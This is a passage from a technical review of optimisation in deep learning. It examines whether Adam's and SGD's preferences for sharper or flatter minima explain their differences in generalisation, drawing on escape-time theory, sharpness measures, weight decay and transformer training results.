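Adam therefore lowers the sum of the square roots of the curvatures in the steep directions, while SGD lowers the sum of the curvatures. Both optimisers move the same way when there is only one steep direction, but the two sums can favour different minima when there are several.

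*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* gives an example where Adam generalises better than SGD. The task is to find which 50 of 10,000 input features matter. The model gives feature $i$ the weight $w_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$ and trains $u$ and $v$ with label noise. Among the minima of this loss, minimising SGD's measure of sharpness is the same as minimising $\sum|w_i|$, and minimising Adam's is the same as minimising $\sum\sqrt{|w_i|}$. The weights $(1,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ have the same first sum, but the second sum is 1 for $(1,0)$ and 1.41 for $(0.5,0.5)$, so Adam's measure favours solutions that use few features. Adam's test loss fell abruptly to near zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell only gradually as the number of examples grew.

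The opposite result came from matrix factorisation, where the network has to recover a low-rank matrix from partial measurements. In this task a small sum of curvatures goes with low rank, so SGD's preference for a small sum is the useful one. In networks of two and five layers, Adam reached a lower value of its own measure than SGD did, but a higher sum of curvatures and a higher test error. The escape-time argument is meant to explain this pattern, in which Adam reaches a sharper minimum and makes more errors, but the theory that predicts it here does not involve barriers.

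The proof for Adam requires $1-\beta_2$ to shrink in proportion to $\eta^2$, leaves out weight decay, and covers only the period after the loss has become small. Language models with negative curvature at nearly every checkpoint, as Cai and colleagues describe, may never reach that period.

### Training without gradient noise

If good generalisation required crossing barriers, training on the full dataset at every step should always do worse than SGD. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021). *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* summarises their result as showing that large-batch and even full-batch training can match the test performance of small-batch SGD, provided the loss includes an explicit penalty on the size of the gradient.

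The penalty matters. In an experiment by Li, Malladi and Arora, full-batch descent without one was much less accurate than SGD until they added Gaussian noise. So gradient noise helps, and a gradient penalty can replace it.

The gradient penalty adds a multiple of $\|\nabla L\|^2$ to the loss. On the two-parameter loss this is mostly $h(y)^2x^2$, which is smaller where the walls are less steep, so the penalty pushes the parameters towards flatter regions whenever they are off the floor, much as noise and overshooting do. It cannot help them cross a barrier. The gradient is zero at a minimum and at a saddle, so the penalty leaves the loss unchanged at both and can only raise it elsewhere on the path. If a gradient penalty is enough to match SGD, then SGD's noise probably helps for some reason other than crossing barriers.

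This inference isn't conclusive, because full-batch descent with a large learning rate can jump over a narrow ridge in a single step. The result also concerns test accuracy, and two networks can be equally accurate without reaching the same region.

### Telling the routes apart

Barrier crossing, instability and drift all predict flatter minima with smaller batches and larger learning rates, so finding this pattern does not show which mechanism is responsible. The table lists some observations that can distinguish the three. Its figures come from the two-basin example and the calculations above.

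| Observation | Barrier crossing | Instability | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the move | Random, with an exponential distribution | Within tens of steps of passing the threshold | Gradual, over about $1/\eta^2$ steps |
| Training loss during the move | Climbs by at least the barrier height | Oscillates from step to step, with spikes | Stays near the floor |
| Lowest path between the start and end points | Has a barrier | Need not have one | Has none |
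| Switch to full-batch training | The move stops | It continues if $h>2/\eta$ | It stops |
| Halve the learning rate | 6 billion steps instead of 140,000 | The curvature limit doubles | Four times as many steps |
| Add momentum of 0.9 and cut the learning rate tenfold | Same exponent | Curvature limit 19 times higher | Almost no change |

The momentum test is useful because it barely changes the other two mechanisms. Full-batch gradient descent with momentum is stable up to a curvature of $2(1+\mu)/\eta$, which is 380 at $\mu=0.9$ and $\eta=0.01$. Plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 moves equally far in the long run, but its limit is 20. If adding momentum in this way made the final minima much sharper, instability would be the likely reason that the minima found without momentum were flatter.

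Yang and colleagues argue that instability does not cause the preference they observe, because the preference appears even when every valley is stable. This argument holds in their two-valley model. It holds for the network only if the curvature at each early checkpoint is below the stochastic threshold, which can be much lower than $2/\eta$ with small batches.

A stronger test would combine existing methods. It would take two checkpoints from the same run, one before and one after the curvature drops, and search for the lowest-loss path between them using the method of Draxler and colleagues. A path with no barrier would show that training did not need to cross one. If every path found had a barrier, repeated runs from the first checkpoint would show whether the waiting times follow an exponential distribution and lengthen as steeply as Kramers' formula predicts when the learning rate falls.

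## Whether flat minima generalise better

Barrier crossing, overshooting and drift can each take an optimiser to a flatter minimum. This matters for test error only if flatter minima generalise better, which is the last premise of the escape-time argument. Most of the evidence for this premise compares networks trained with the same optimiser. The argument depends on comparing minima found by SGD with those found by Adam, for which the evidence is thinner and mixed.

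### Why flatness might help

The oldest argument that flat minima generalise better is based on description length. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum in 1997 as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. Weights in such a region can be stored at low precision with little effect on the predictions, and a model that takes fewer bits to describe should overfit less. In the two-basin example, keeping the loss within 0.05 of its minimum means storing the weights to within 0.1 in the sharp basin but only 0.32 in the flat one, which saves about 1.7 bits for each such direction. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that the original derivation relies on strong assumptions, including a discrete set of possible functions.

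Another reason is that the test loss has a similar shape to the training loss, but its minima lie in slightly different places. If the test minimum is 0.1 away from the training minimum, the test loss at the training minimum is 0.05 above its lowest value when the curvature is 10, but only 0.005 above when the curvature is 1. He, Huang and Yuan (2019), in *Asymmetric Valleys*, measured such a shift in a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. After they removed the difference in height, the training and test curves along one direction differed by up to 0.223. Shifting the test curve sideways by 0.4 reduced the largest difference to 0.034.

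The most formal reason comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the test loss of a network with random noise added to its weights. Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, be Gaussian with the same spread and centred on zero. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$L(\theta)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)+\sqrt{\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2n}}.$$

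The middle term is the average rise in training loss that the noise causes. The last term grows with the distance of the weights from the centre of the prior. A flat minimum tolerates a larger $\sigma$, which shrinks the last term, but large weights can cancel this benefit. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) therefore concludes that sharpness cannot ensure generalisation without some control on the size of the weights. According to *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), almost all generalisation bounds are also too loose to guarantee anything about current networks.

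### The large-batch experiments

Keskar and colleagues revived the idea that flat minima generalise better in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). Networks trained with large batches did worse on new data than those trained with small batches, and reached markedly sharper minima. Sharpness was measured as the largest rise in loss within a small neighbourhood of the minimum. In *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), Hoffer and colleagues summarise the proposed explanation as the noise of small batches pushing the weights out of the basins of sharp minima and towards flatter ones. Escape-time theory is an attempt to quantify this proposed effect.

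Large batches also mean fewer updates for the same number of passes through the data. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, reports that Hoffer and colleagues attributed the large-batch generalisation gap to this shortage and removed it by changing the number of updates. Other researchers lost no accuracy on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images, once they raised the learning rate in proportion and warmed it up gradually. Longer runs and higher learning rates may also lead to flatter minima, so these results don't refute the link between flatness and generalisation, but they do show that the gap depends on how the run is tuned. Batch size could also affect sharpness and test error separately, in which case their correlation would not be causal.

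### The same function at different curvatures

Dinh and colleagues object that curvature is not a property of the function a network computes. Take a network with one hidden unit and two weights,

$$f(x)=b\,\max(0,\,ax).$$

The hidden unit is a rectifier, which passes positive inputs on and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying $a$ by 10 and dividing $b$ by 10 leaves $f(x)$ unchanged for every input, so test error cannot change either. For one training example with input 1 and target 1, the squared-error loss is $\frac12(ab-1)^2$. Every positive pair with $ab=1$ is a minimum, and the Hessian there is

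$$H=\begin{pmatrix}b^2&1\\1&a^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and $a^2+b^2$. At $a=b=1$ the curvature is 2. At $a=10$ and $b=0.1$ it is 100.

Dinh and colleagues prove that, for any minimum of a rectifier network where the Hessian is non-zero, there are others that compute the same function and have arbitrarily large curvature. Therefore, for any sharp network that generalises badly, there is a sharper one that generalises well.

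This matters because SGD and Adam can end at different equivalent points. If the two-weight network starts at $a=2$ and $b=0.1$, SGD with small steps keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant and ends at $a=2.06$ and $b=0.49$, where the curvature is 4.5. When gradients are steady, Adam moves both weights about equally far at each step. If the distances are treated as exactly equal, Adam keeps $a-b$ constant and ends at $a=2.33$ and $b=0.43$, where the curvature is 5.6. Adam's minimum is therefore 26% sharper, although both networks compute the same function.

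Zhou and colleagues reply that rescaling multiplies all the curvatures within one layer by the same factor, so it cannot turn every sharp minimum into a flat one. That is correct, but rescaling can still turn any flat minimum into a sharp one, which is enough to break the link between flatness and test error. They add that their own definition of flatness, based on the volume of the basin, would still work with a measure of volume that rescaling does not change, but they leave finding one to future work.

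A measure of volume that rescaling leaves unchanged would not help for networks like this one, because it would make every minimum equally flat. Dinh and colleagues prove that the connected low-loss region around a minimum has infinite volume. In the example, the loss is below 0.05 when $ab$ lies between 0.68 and 1.32. At each $a$ this strip is $0.63/a$ wide, so its area between $a=1$ and $a=A$ is $0.63\ln A$, which grows without limit as $A$ increases. Their proof finds infinitely many separate rescaled copies of a small patch inside the region. Under the unchanged measure, all the copies would have the same size, so the total would again be infinite. Weight decay avoids the problem by making the loss depend on the scale of each layer.

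### Sharpness relative to the size of the weights

A more successful reply is to measure sharpness in a way that rescaling does not affect. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, allows each weight to move by an amount proportional to its size. One version is

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\rho|\theta_i|}L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta).$$

The table compares it with ordinary measures on the two-weight network.

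| Weights | Curvature | Rise in loss if both weights grow by 0.1 | Rise in loss if both weights grow by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1$, $b=1$ | 2 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| $a=10$, $b=0.1$ | 100 | 0.52 | 0.022 |

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) show in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that adaptive sharpness is also unaffected by the main rescalings in residual networks and vision transformers. But it still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs drives both the loss and the sharpness towards zero without changing any prediction. The paper therefore also uses a version with normalised outputs.

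*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* builds on another sharpness measure, which Jang and colleagues derived from the Fisher information matrix in 2022. Rescaling a rectifier network does not change this measure. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) measures sharpness as the negative Rényi entropy of the Hessian and reports that this correlates strongly with generalisation.

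*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) combines ordinary sharpness with the size of the weights, because simple rescalings that reduce one often increase the other. Its guarantees apply to an idealised learner that minimises loss, sharpness and weight size together, so they do not show that Adam or SGD finds such solutions.

### Asymmetric valleys

A minimum can also be steep on one side and gentle on the other. He et al. call a direction asymmetric if, over a range of distances from the minimum, the loss rises with a slope below $p$ on one side and above $cp$ on the other, where $c>1$. Along one direction at a minimum of a 110-layer network, the slope was below 0.2 on one side and above 1.5 on the other. They found asymmetric directions with $c$ above 2 at every minimum they examined, in three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

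In a valley with one steep side and one gentle side, the best place to stop is on the gentle side of the training minimum. Suppose the slopes are 0.2 and 1.5, and the test loss is the training loss shifted sideways by 0.4, equally likely in either direction. At the training minimum, the test loss is on average $\frac12(0.2\times0.4+1.5\times0.4)=0.34$ above its lowest value. At a point 0.4 along the gentle side, the average is 0.08, although the training loss is 0.08 higher than at the minimum.

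Averaging the weights that SGD visits produces this kind of offset, because SGD spends more steps on the gentle side of the valley. For a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, the averaged weights reached 80.7% test accuracy. Running SGD from those weights with a small learning rate led to a nearby point with higher training accuracy but only 76.6% test accuracy. For two other networks, averaging gained less than one percentage point. He and colleagues found no bump in the loss between the two solutions for any of the three networks, so each pair lay in one valley.

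They found the same for batch size. They trained a network for 200 epochs with batches of 128, then for another 80 with batches of 32. Test accuracy rose, training accuracy fell, and the loss again had no bump between the two solutions. The second solution looked wider along random directions, as in the large-batch experiments, but SGD had not left the valley. Where this happens, escape times do not explain the difference in test accuracy.

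Zhou and colleagues cite the work of He and colleagues as a reason to define flatness by volume. But He and colleagues compared points within asymmetric valleys, and every minimum they examined was asymmetric, so their results do not show that asymmetric valleys are better than other valleys.

Volume and curvature also do not always rank minima in the same order. A parabolic basin with two parameters, barrier height $\Delta L$ and curvatures $h_1$ and $h_2$ has area $2\pi\Delta L/\sqrt{h_1h_2}$. For a barrier height of 0.05, the area is 0.99 if the curvatures are 10 and 0.01, and 0.31 if both are 1. The first basin is flatter by volume but sharper by both its largest curvature and the sum of its curvatures.

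The disagreement can be far greater in a network. With 1,000 directions, the basin's volume is proportional to $\Delta L^{500}$, so raising the barrier height $\Delta L$ by 10% multiplies the volume by more than $10^{20}$ without changing any curvature.

### Correlations across many networks

Jiang and colleagues carried out the first large test. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values of seven settings, and stopped each at the same training loss. They compared networks that differed in only one setting, and calculated Kendall's rank correlation between a measure of sharpness and the gap between test and training error. The correlation is 1 if both rank the networks in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and $-1$ if they are opposite.

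The table shows results for the best of the sharpness measures, which scales perturbations to the size of the weights. For comparison, the last column gives the score from ranking the networks by their true gap plus random errors of about two percentage points.

| Setting varied | Sharpness | True gap plus noise |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Learning rate | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.39 |
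| Batch size | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Optimiser | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Width | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Dropout | 0.15 | 0.66 |

Jiang and colleagues found that sharpness measures tracked generalisation better overall than the other families they tried, and their results for learning rate and batch size fit the large-batch experiments. But they warn that a setting may change both sharpness and generalisation without one causing the other.

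Adaptive sharpness was a much worse predictor of generalisation on larger and more modern networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. They also tested 50 copies of BERT, a language model, that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. On test sets unlike the training data, the copies' errors differed widely, in one case from 45% to 95%, but their correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

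Among 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an image and text model, those in sharper minima tended to have lower error on unfamiliar kinds of images. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to low learning rates, which leave the fine-tuned network in a sharper minimum but preserve more of the features it learned from the original, much larger dataset.

To check whether transformers or large datasets were responsible, they also trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, using SGD with momentum. Among residual networks trained with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), sharper minima had higher test error. Across all the residual networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or $-0.36$, depending on whether they normalised the outputs. For the transformers, it was as low as $-0.68$.

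This is partly because the right measure depends on the task. Andriushchenko and colleagues study a linear model in which each weight is a product of two parameters. With a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average adaptive sharpness is the sum of the absolute weights, and worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest absolute weight. The weights $(1,0)$ are flatter than $(0.7,0.7)$ on average but sharper in the worst case. Average sharpness is the better guide to generalisation if only a few inputs matter, and worst-case sharpness is better if all of them do.

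*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports that weight decay and data augmentation often lead to sharper minima that can generalise better. In its small classification problems, a tighter boundary between the classes increased sharpness even when the network made no errors on new data.

The best way to test whether flatness itself improves generalisation is to change it directly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is meant to do this by minimising the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights, and it often improves test accuracy. But *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that SAM may converge to a minimum that is not flat, so its success may not be due to flatness. A related method does converge to a flat minimum, but it generalises worse than SGD on some convex problems.

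### Comparing one optimiser with another

A correlation between flatness and test error within each optimiser does not show that flatness explains the difference between optimisers. In an invented example, three SGD runs have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and test errors of 5%, 6% and 7%, while three Adam runs have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 6%, 7% and 8%. Flatter minima have lower test error within each optimiser, but Adam's minima are all flatter than SGD's and its average error is higher. The residual networks on CIFAR-10 show the same kind of reversal when runs are grouped by data augmentation instead of by optimiser.

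In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, sharpness correctly ordered about 65% of pairs that differed only in the optimiser (a correlation of 0.30), compared with 88% of pairs that differed only in the learning rate. Optimisers are harder to rank, since even a noisy version of the true generalisation gap correctly ordered only 69% of pairs. Ranking the three optimisers by how well people expected them to generalise did no better than chance, which suggests there was little consistent difference between them for sharpness to explain.

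Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, combine sharpness with a measure of complexity, as PAC-Bayes theory recommends. They take pairs of networks in which one is both flatter and simpler, and count how often that network has the larger gap between test and training loss. By chance, this would happen in 50% of pairs. They measure complexity by either the size of the weights or the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of examples. They measure sharpness by either the sum of curvatures, adjusted for the size of the weights, or the average rise in loss when every weight moves at random by about half its size.

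| Networks | Complexity measure | Errors with curvature | Errors with large moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, SGD | Weights | 49.5% | 3.4% |
| Vision transformer, AdamW | Weights | 39.8% | 7.0% |
| Several architectures, one optimiser | Weights | 65.6% | 29.9% |
| Several architectures, one optimiser | Outputs | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Several architectures and optimisers | Weights | 64.6% | 27.0% |
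| Several architectures and optimisers | Outputs | 11.5% | 6.6% |

Curvature at the minimum, which Xie and colleagues use in their escape formulas, usually predicts the generalisation gap less well than sharpness measured over large moves in the weights. The latter does well even for the transformer, but prediction is harder when the optimiser varies. A linear fit on sharpness and complexity, measured by output size, explains 88% of the variation in the gap across architectures, but only 32% when the optimiser varies too.

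Even the 6.6% is weak support for the premise. The count leaves out every pair in which one network is flatter but more complex, and most of the predictive accuracy may come from output size, which predicts well when combined with almost any measure of sharpness. Cheng and colleagues also predict test loss rather than test error, which favours output size. Larger outputs increase the loss on each wrong answer, so output size can predict the difference in loss between two networks that make the same number of mistakes.

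Direct comparisons of SGD with Adam variants also depend on the flatness measure. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* found flatter minima with SGD, as expected if flatter minima generalise better. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* found a flatter minimum with Adam, even though SGD was slightly more accurate there too.

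## Whether the test-error gap fits the explanation

In many comparisons on convolutional image networks, SGD generalises better than Adam, but the size of the gap depends on how carefully people tune each optimiser and how they apply weight decay. On language tasks, Adam usually does better.

### The gap before and after tuning

Wilson and colleagues ran each comparison five times. On CIFAR-10, SGD reached a test error of 7.65%. The best adaptive method, RMSProp, reached 9.60%. RMSProp scales its steps as Adam does but doesn't average the gradient. On a network that predicts the next character of *War and Peace*, SGD had the lowest test loss, with RMSProp close behind. The other two tasks were parsing, which means breaking sentences into nested phrases. In one, SGD scored 91.24 out of 100 on held-out sentences after 31 passes through the data, and Adam scored 91.11 after 6. In the other,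 Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst held-out result.

On CIFAR-10 the adaptive methods also ended with higher training error than SGD. Some of the two-point gap in test error therefore comes from fitting the training data less well, which escape times are not meant to explain. The parsing results are more direct evidence about generalisation, because Adam fitted the training sentences well and still did worse on new ones, but the margins were small.

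Wilson and colleagues tuned the initial learning rate and its decay, and left every other setting at its default. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, repeated that search with Wilson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 code and got the same gap. When they also tuned the momentum and Adam's constant $\epsilon$, all four optimisers they compared reached nearly the same test error. In their own training set-up, tuning only the learning-rate schedule removed the difference. On CIFAR-100, Adam did worse than SGD with momentum when they tuned only the learning rate, and better when they tuned everything.

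Adam's $\epsilon$ complicates the lesson. Adam divides each step by $\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon$. If typical gradients are 0.001 in one weight and 0.1 in another, the divisors differ by a factor of about 100 with the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$. With $\epsilon=10$, they are 10.001 and 10.1, so Adam with a correspondingly larger learning rate is nearly the same as SGD with momentum. The best $\epsilon$ for the adaptive methods varied over ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. On ImageNet, the best result came from a close relative of Adam with $\epsilon=9{,}475$.

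When Adam catches up with SGD by turning into SGD, the result does not count against premise 3 (that Adam's adaptive scaling makes it slower to leave basins, or less selective between them), because the change removes the adaptive scaling. The result with the schedule alone is harder to reconcile with the premise, because the gap closed with the scaling still in place. A defender can answer that escape times depend steeply on the learning rate, so a better schedule could change which basin Adam ends in. That is true, but then the gap depends on the particular schedules used, whereas the argument presents it as a property of the optimisers.

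*How much progress have we made in neural network training?*, a 2020 paper on benchmarking optimisers, objects that comparisons based on random search over settings can exaggerate the importance of tuning. Choi and colleagues used between 10 and 100 training runs for each optimiser and task, and few people could run that many for a large network. For someone who mostly uses default settings, the gap that Wilson and colleagues found is the relevant one.

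Recent comparisons on convolutional networks still tend to favour SGD, as in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* and *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*. Shi and colleagues (2026) call convergence to sharp minima a widely accepted explanation of Adam's weaker generalisation. Hardly anyone trains language models with SGD, so there is little to compare there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains AdamW and gives 0.1 as a typical weight decay for language-model training. New optimisers such as Muon compete with AdamW rather than SGD.

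### Decoupled weight decay

Most training runs keep the weights small, for example with an L2 penalty, which adds $\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss and therefore $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient. With plain SGD, the penalty shrinks every weight by the same fraction, $\eta\lambda$, at each step.

Adam scales the penalty's gradient by the same adaptive factor as the loss gradient, so weight $i$ shrinks by a fraction of about $\eta\lambda/\sqrt{\hat v_i}$ per step, and weights with larger gradients are regularised less. At $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, a weight with typical gradients of 0.01 shrinks by a fraction of 0.00005 per step, while one with typical gradients of 0.0001 shrinks by 0.005, a hundred times faster.

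Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed taking the shrinkage out of the gradient. Their optimiser, AdamW, leaves the loss gradient's path through Adam unchanged and shrinks the weights separately. In the form that most software uses, the step is

$$\theta_t=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

They tested this on a 26-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Adam's best results were about as good with the L2 penalty as without it, whereas SGD's improved with the penalty. AdamW's best results were close to SGD's, and in longer runs its test error was 15% lower than Adam's in relative terms. AdamW also had lower test error than Adam at similar training loss, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the training data better.

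In the long runs, which lasted 1,800 passes through the data, the learning curves of Adam and AdamW often coincided for the first half of training and separated later. This fits poorly with escapes, because the learning rate fell throughout and had halved by the midpoint. In the Gaussian formulas, halving the learning rate doubles the exponent and makes escapes far rarer, so the two optimisers diverged when escapes should have been stopping. However, coinciding curves do not prove that the two runs were in the same basin.

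### A test in Xie and colleagues' own table

Xie and colleagues compared SGD with momentum, Adam and AdamW on five image networks, at two strengths of weight decay. The table gives test errors in per cent.

| Network and dataset | SGD, decay 0.0005 | Adam, 0.0005 | AdamW, 0.0005 | SGD, decay 0.0001 | Adam, 0.0001 | AdamW, 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
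| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 21.5 | 27.2 | 23.0 | 24.9 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 19.8 | 25.1 | 21.6 | 21.0 | 24.4 | 22.2 |
| GoogLeNet, CIFAR-100 | 21.2 | 26.1 | 21.3 | 21.9 | 24.6 | 21.7 |

At the stronger setting, AdamW closes between 67% and 98% of the gap between Adam and SGD. Both AdamW and SGD shrink the weights by about 0.0005 per step. SGD does so with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.0005, and AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decoupled coefficient of 0.5.

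Adam and AdamW have the same adaptive scaling. Decoupled decay can enter Xie and colleagues' escape formula only through the shape of the basin, and in the two-basin example it barely changes that. Loshchilov and Hutter show that, if Adam's divisors $s_i$ stayed fixed, AdamW would take the same steps as a version of Adam that minimises the loss plus

$$\frac\lambda2\sum_i s_i\theta_i^2.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$ and divisors of 0.32 and 0.1, this adds 0.16 to the sharp basin's curvature of 10 and 0.05 to the flat basin's curvature of 1, so the theory predicts that AdamW should be about as poor as Adam at selecting flat minima. Xie and colleagues loosely draw the same conclusion, saying that variants of Adam may also select flat minima poorly because they keep its scaling. But in their table, AdamW closes most of the test-error gap between Adam and SGD.

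The right-hand half of the table shows how much of the gap comes from weight decay alone. Going from the weaker to the stronger setting lowers SGD's error and raises Adam's on all five networks. On ResNet-34, the gap between the two optimisers is 0.6 points at the weaker setting and 5.6 at the stronger. At the weaker setting, AdamW beats SGD on four of the five networks.

Xie and colleagues reasonably regard the weaker setting as an unfair baseline, because SGD does better with more decay. With each optimiser at the better of its two settings, SGD still leads on every network, but its lead over AdamW is less than 0.1 points on three of them. The lead is 1.5 points on ResNet-34 and 1.7 on DenseNet-121, several times the variation between runs. Xie and colleagues also chose SGD's learning rate from seven values and left AdamW's at its default, so tuning might also explain some of the remaining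 gap.

Premise 3 can therefore explain at most the part of the test-error gap that remains after decoupling. That part is close to zero on CIFAR-10 and up to two points on CIFAR-100, so the premise cannot explain the five-point differences that made the gap look important.

### The best reply for escape times

The strongest defence I can construct for the escape-time account is that weight decay changes escape times. Residual and densely connected networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network so that only the direction of a layer's weights affects the output. If weight decay halves the length of the weights, an Adam step of the same size turns them through twice the angle. This is equivalent to doubling the learning rate, which halves the exponent in Adam's escape time. If the exponent falls from 20 to 10, a basin that Adam would never have left becomes one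 that it leaves within an ordinary run.

On this view, Adam with an L2 penalty generalises badly because its most active weights stay too long and its effective learning rate too low, and AdamW repairs this. The defence has a cost. The cause of the gap is no longer adaptive scaling as such, but a side effect that the scaling has on the penalty, and anyone could remove it by raising the learning rate or changing the decay. It also predicts that a stronger L2 penalty should help Adam, since the weights would be shorter. In Xie and colleagues' table it made Adam worse every time. (The penalty shrinks some weights far more than others, so this prediction is less firm than it would be for AdamW.)

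A weaker defence starts from the sum above. AdamW penalises a weight more heavily if its past gradients were large, and near a minimum gradients are larger along steep directions. The penalty might therefore draw AdamW towards flatter regions. Flatness could then still explain test error, but AdamW would reach flat regions without having to escape from sharp ones.

### Transformers, where Adam is ahead

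On transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, the practical question is why SGD trains so badly. Choi and colleagues tuned both optimisers on a transformer that predicts text. Adam needed 60% as many steps as SGD with momentum to reach a target error, and a quarter as many as plain SGD to reach the same final result.

Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, attribute the difference to heavy-tailed noise. They measured the size of the whole noise vector for each batch in two models. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where SGD does better than Adam, the sizes clustered near their average. For BERT, where Adam does better, a few were far larger than the rest, and the estimated variance had not settled after about ten million samples. The objection that pooling many parameters makes Gaussian noise look heavy-tailed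 does not apply to this result, because they measured one number per batch.

A single huge gradient can ruin an SGD step. On the loss $\frac12x^2$ with noise of infinite variance, the mean squared gradient is infinite after every step, whatever fixed learning rates SGD uses. Clipping the gradient prevents this. Zhang and colleagues prove that with a tail index of 1.5 the gradient under clipped SGD shrinks as $K^{-0.2}$ after $K$ steps, and that no method can do better in general. When the variance is finite, the rate is $K^{-0.25}$. Clipping sped SGD up on BERT but did not close the gap with Adam. A version that clips each coordinate separately, with limits that adapt to the noise, did better than Adam.

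These measurements are hard to reconcile with the explanation from Zhou and colleagues, who attribute SGD's advantage on image networks to heavy-tailed noise that drives it out of sharp basins. Zhang and colleagues found heavy-tailed noise on the task where SGD does worse than Adam, and thin-tailed noise where it does better.

Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested the noise explanation by training two image networks and three language models with increasingly large batches, up to the full training set, which removes the noise. They tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size. On the language tasks, Adam's advantage stayed the same or grew as the batches got larger, although it should have shrunk if it came from coping with noise. Larger batches helped Adam make more progress per step but hardly helped SGD.

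They then looked for the simplest algorithm that behaves like Adam without noise. Setting $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$ to zero turns Adam into sign descent, whose step is $-\eta$ times the sign of each gradient coordinate. In full-batch training, sign descent with momentum closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam. With small batches it was sometimes worse than SGD, so Adam's averages seem to help when there is noise.

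Their experiments are limited because they measured training loss, used a constant learning rate, and had enough compute for so few full-batch steps that the results may describe only the beginning of training. But the training-loss gap appears without noise, so the experiments can rule out noise as its main cause without reaching the end of training.

A later paper led by Kunstner, *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), traces the problem to the data. Most words are rare, but together they make up much of any text. Gradient descent learns them slowly because each contributes little to the average gradient, while Adam and sign descent move at a similar speed whatever the size of the gradient. The same argument applies to a coordinate whose gradients are a thousand times smaller than its neighbour's. Research on noise continues,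 though, and *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* argues that sign-based steps suit heavy tails.

### What escape times predict for transformers

In full-batch experiments, SGD still trains transformers worse than Adam, even though using the whole training set in every batch removes gradient noise and therefore noise-driven escape. This counts against an escape-time explanation in which heavy-tailed noise throws SGD out of good basins too often for it to settle.

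Xie and colleagues' claim that Adam leaves nearly flat saddles faster than SGD fits better here. Their calculation relies on noise, but the argument also works without it. Near a saddle with curvature $-0.0001$, at a distance of 0.01, the gradient is $10^{-6}$. SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 moves $10^{-7}$ per step, and Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 moves about 0.001 once its averages have adjusted. This may be part of why Adam trains transformers faster, but it doesn't explain why that advantage is so much smaller on image networks.

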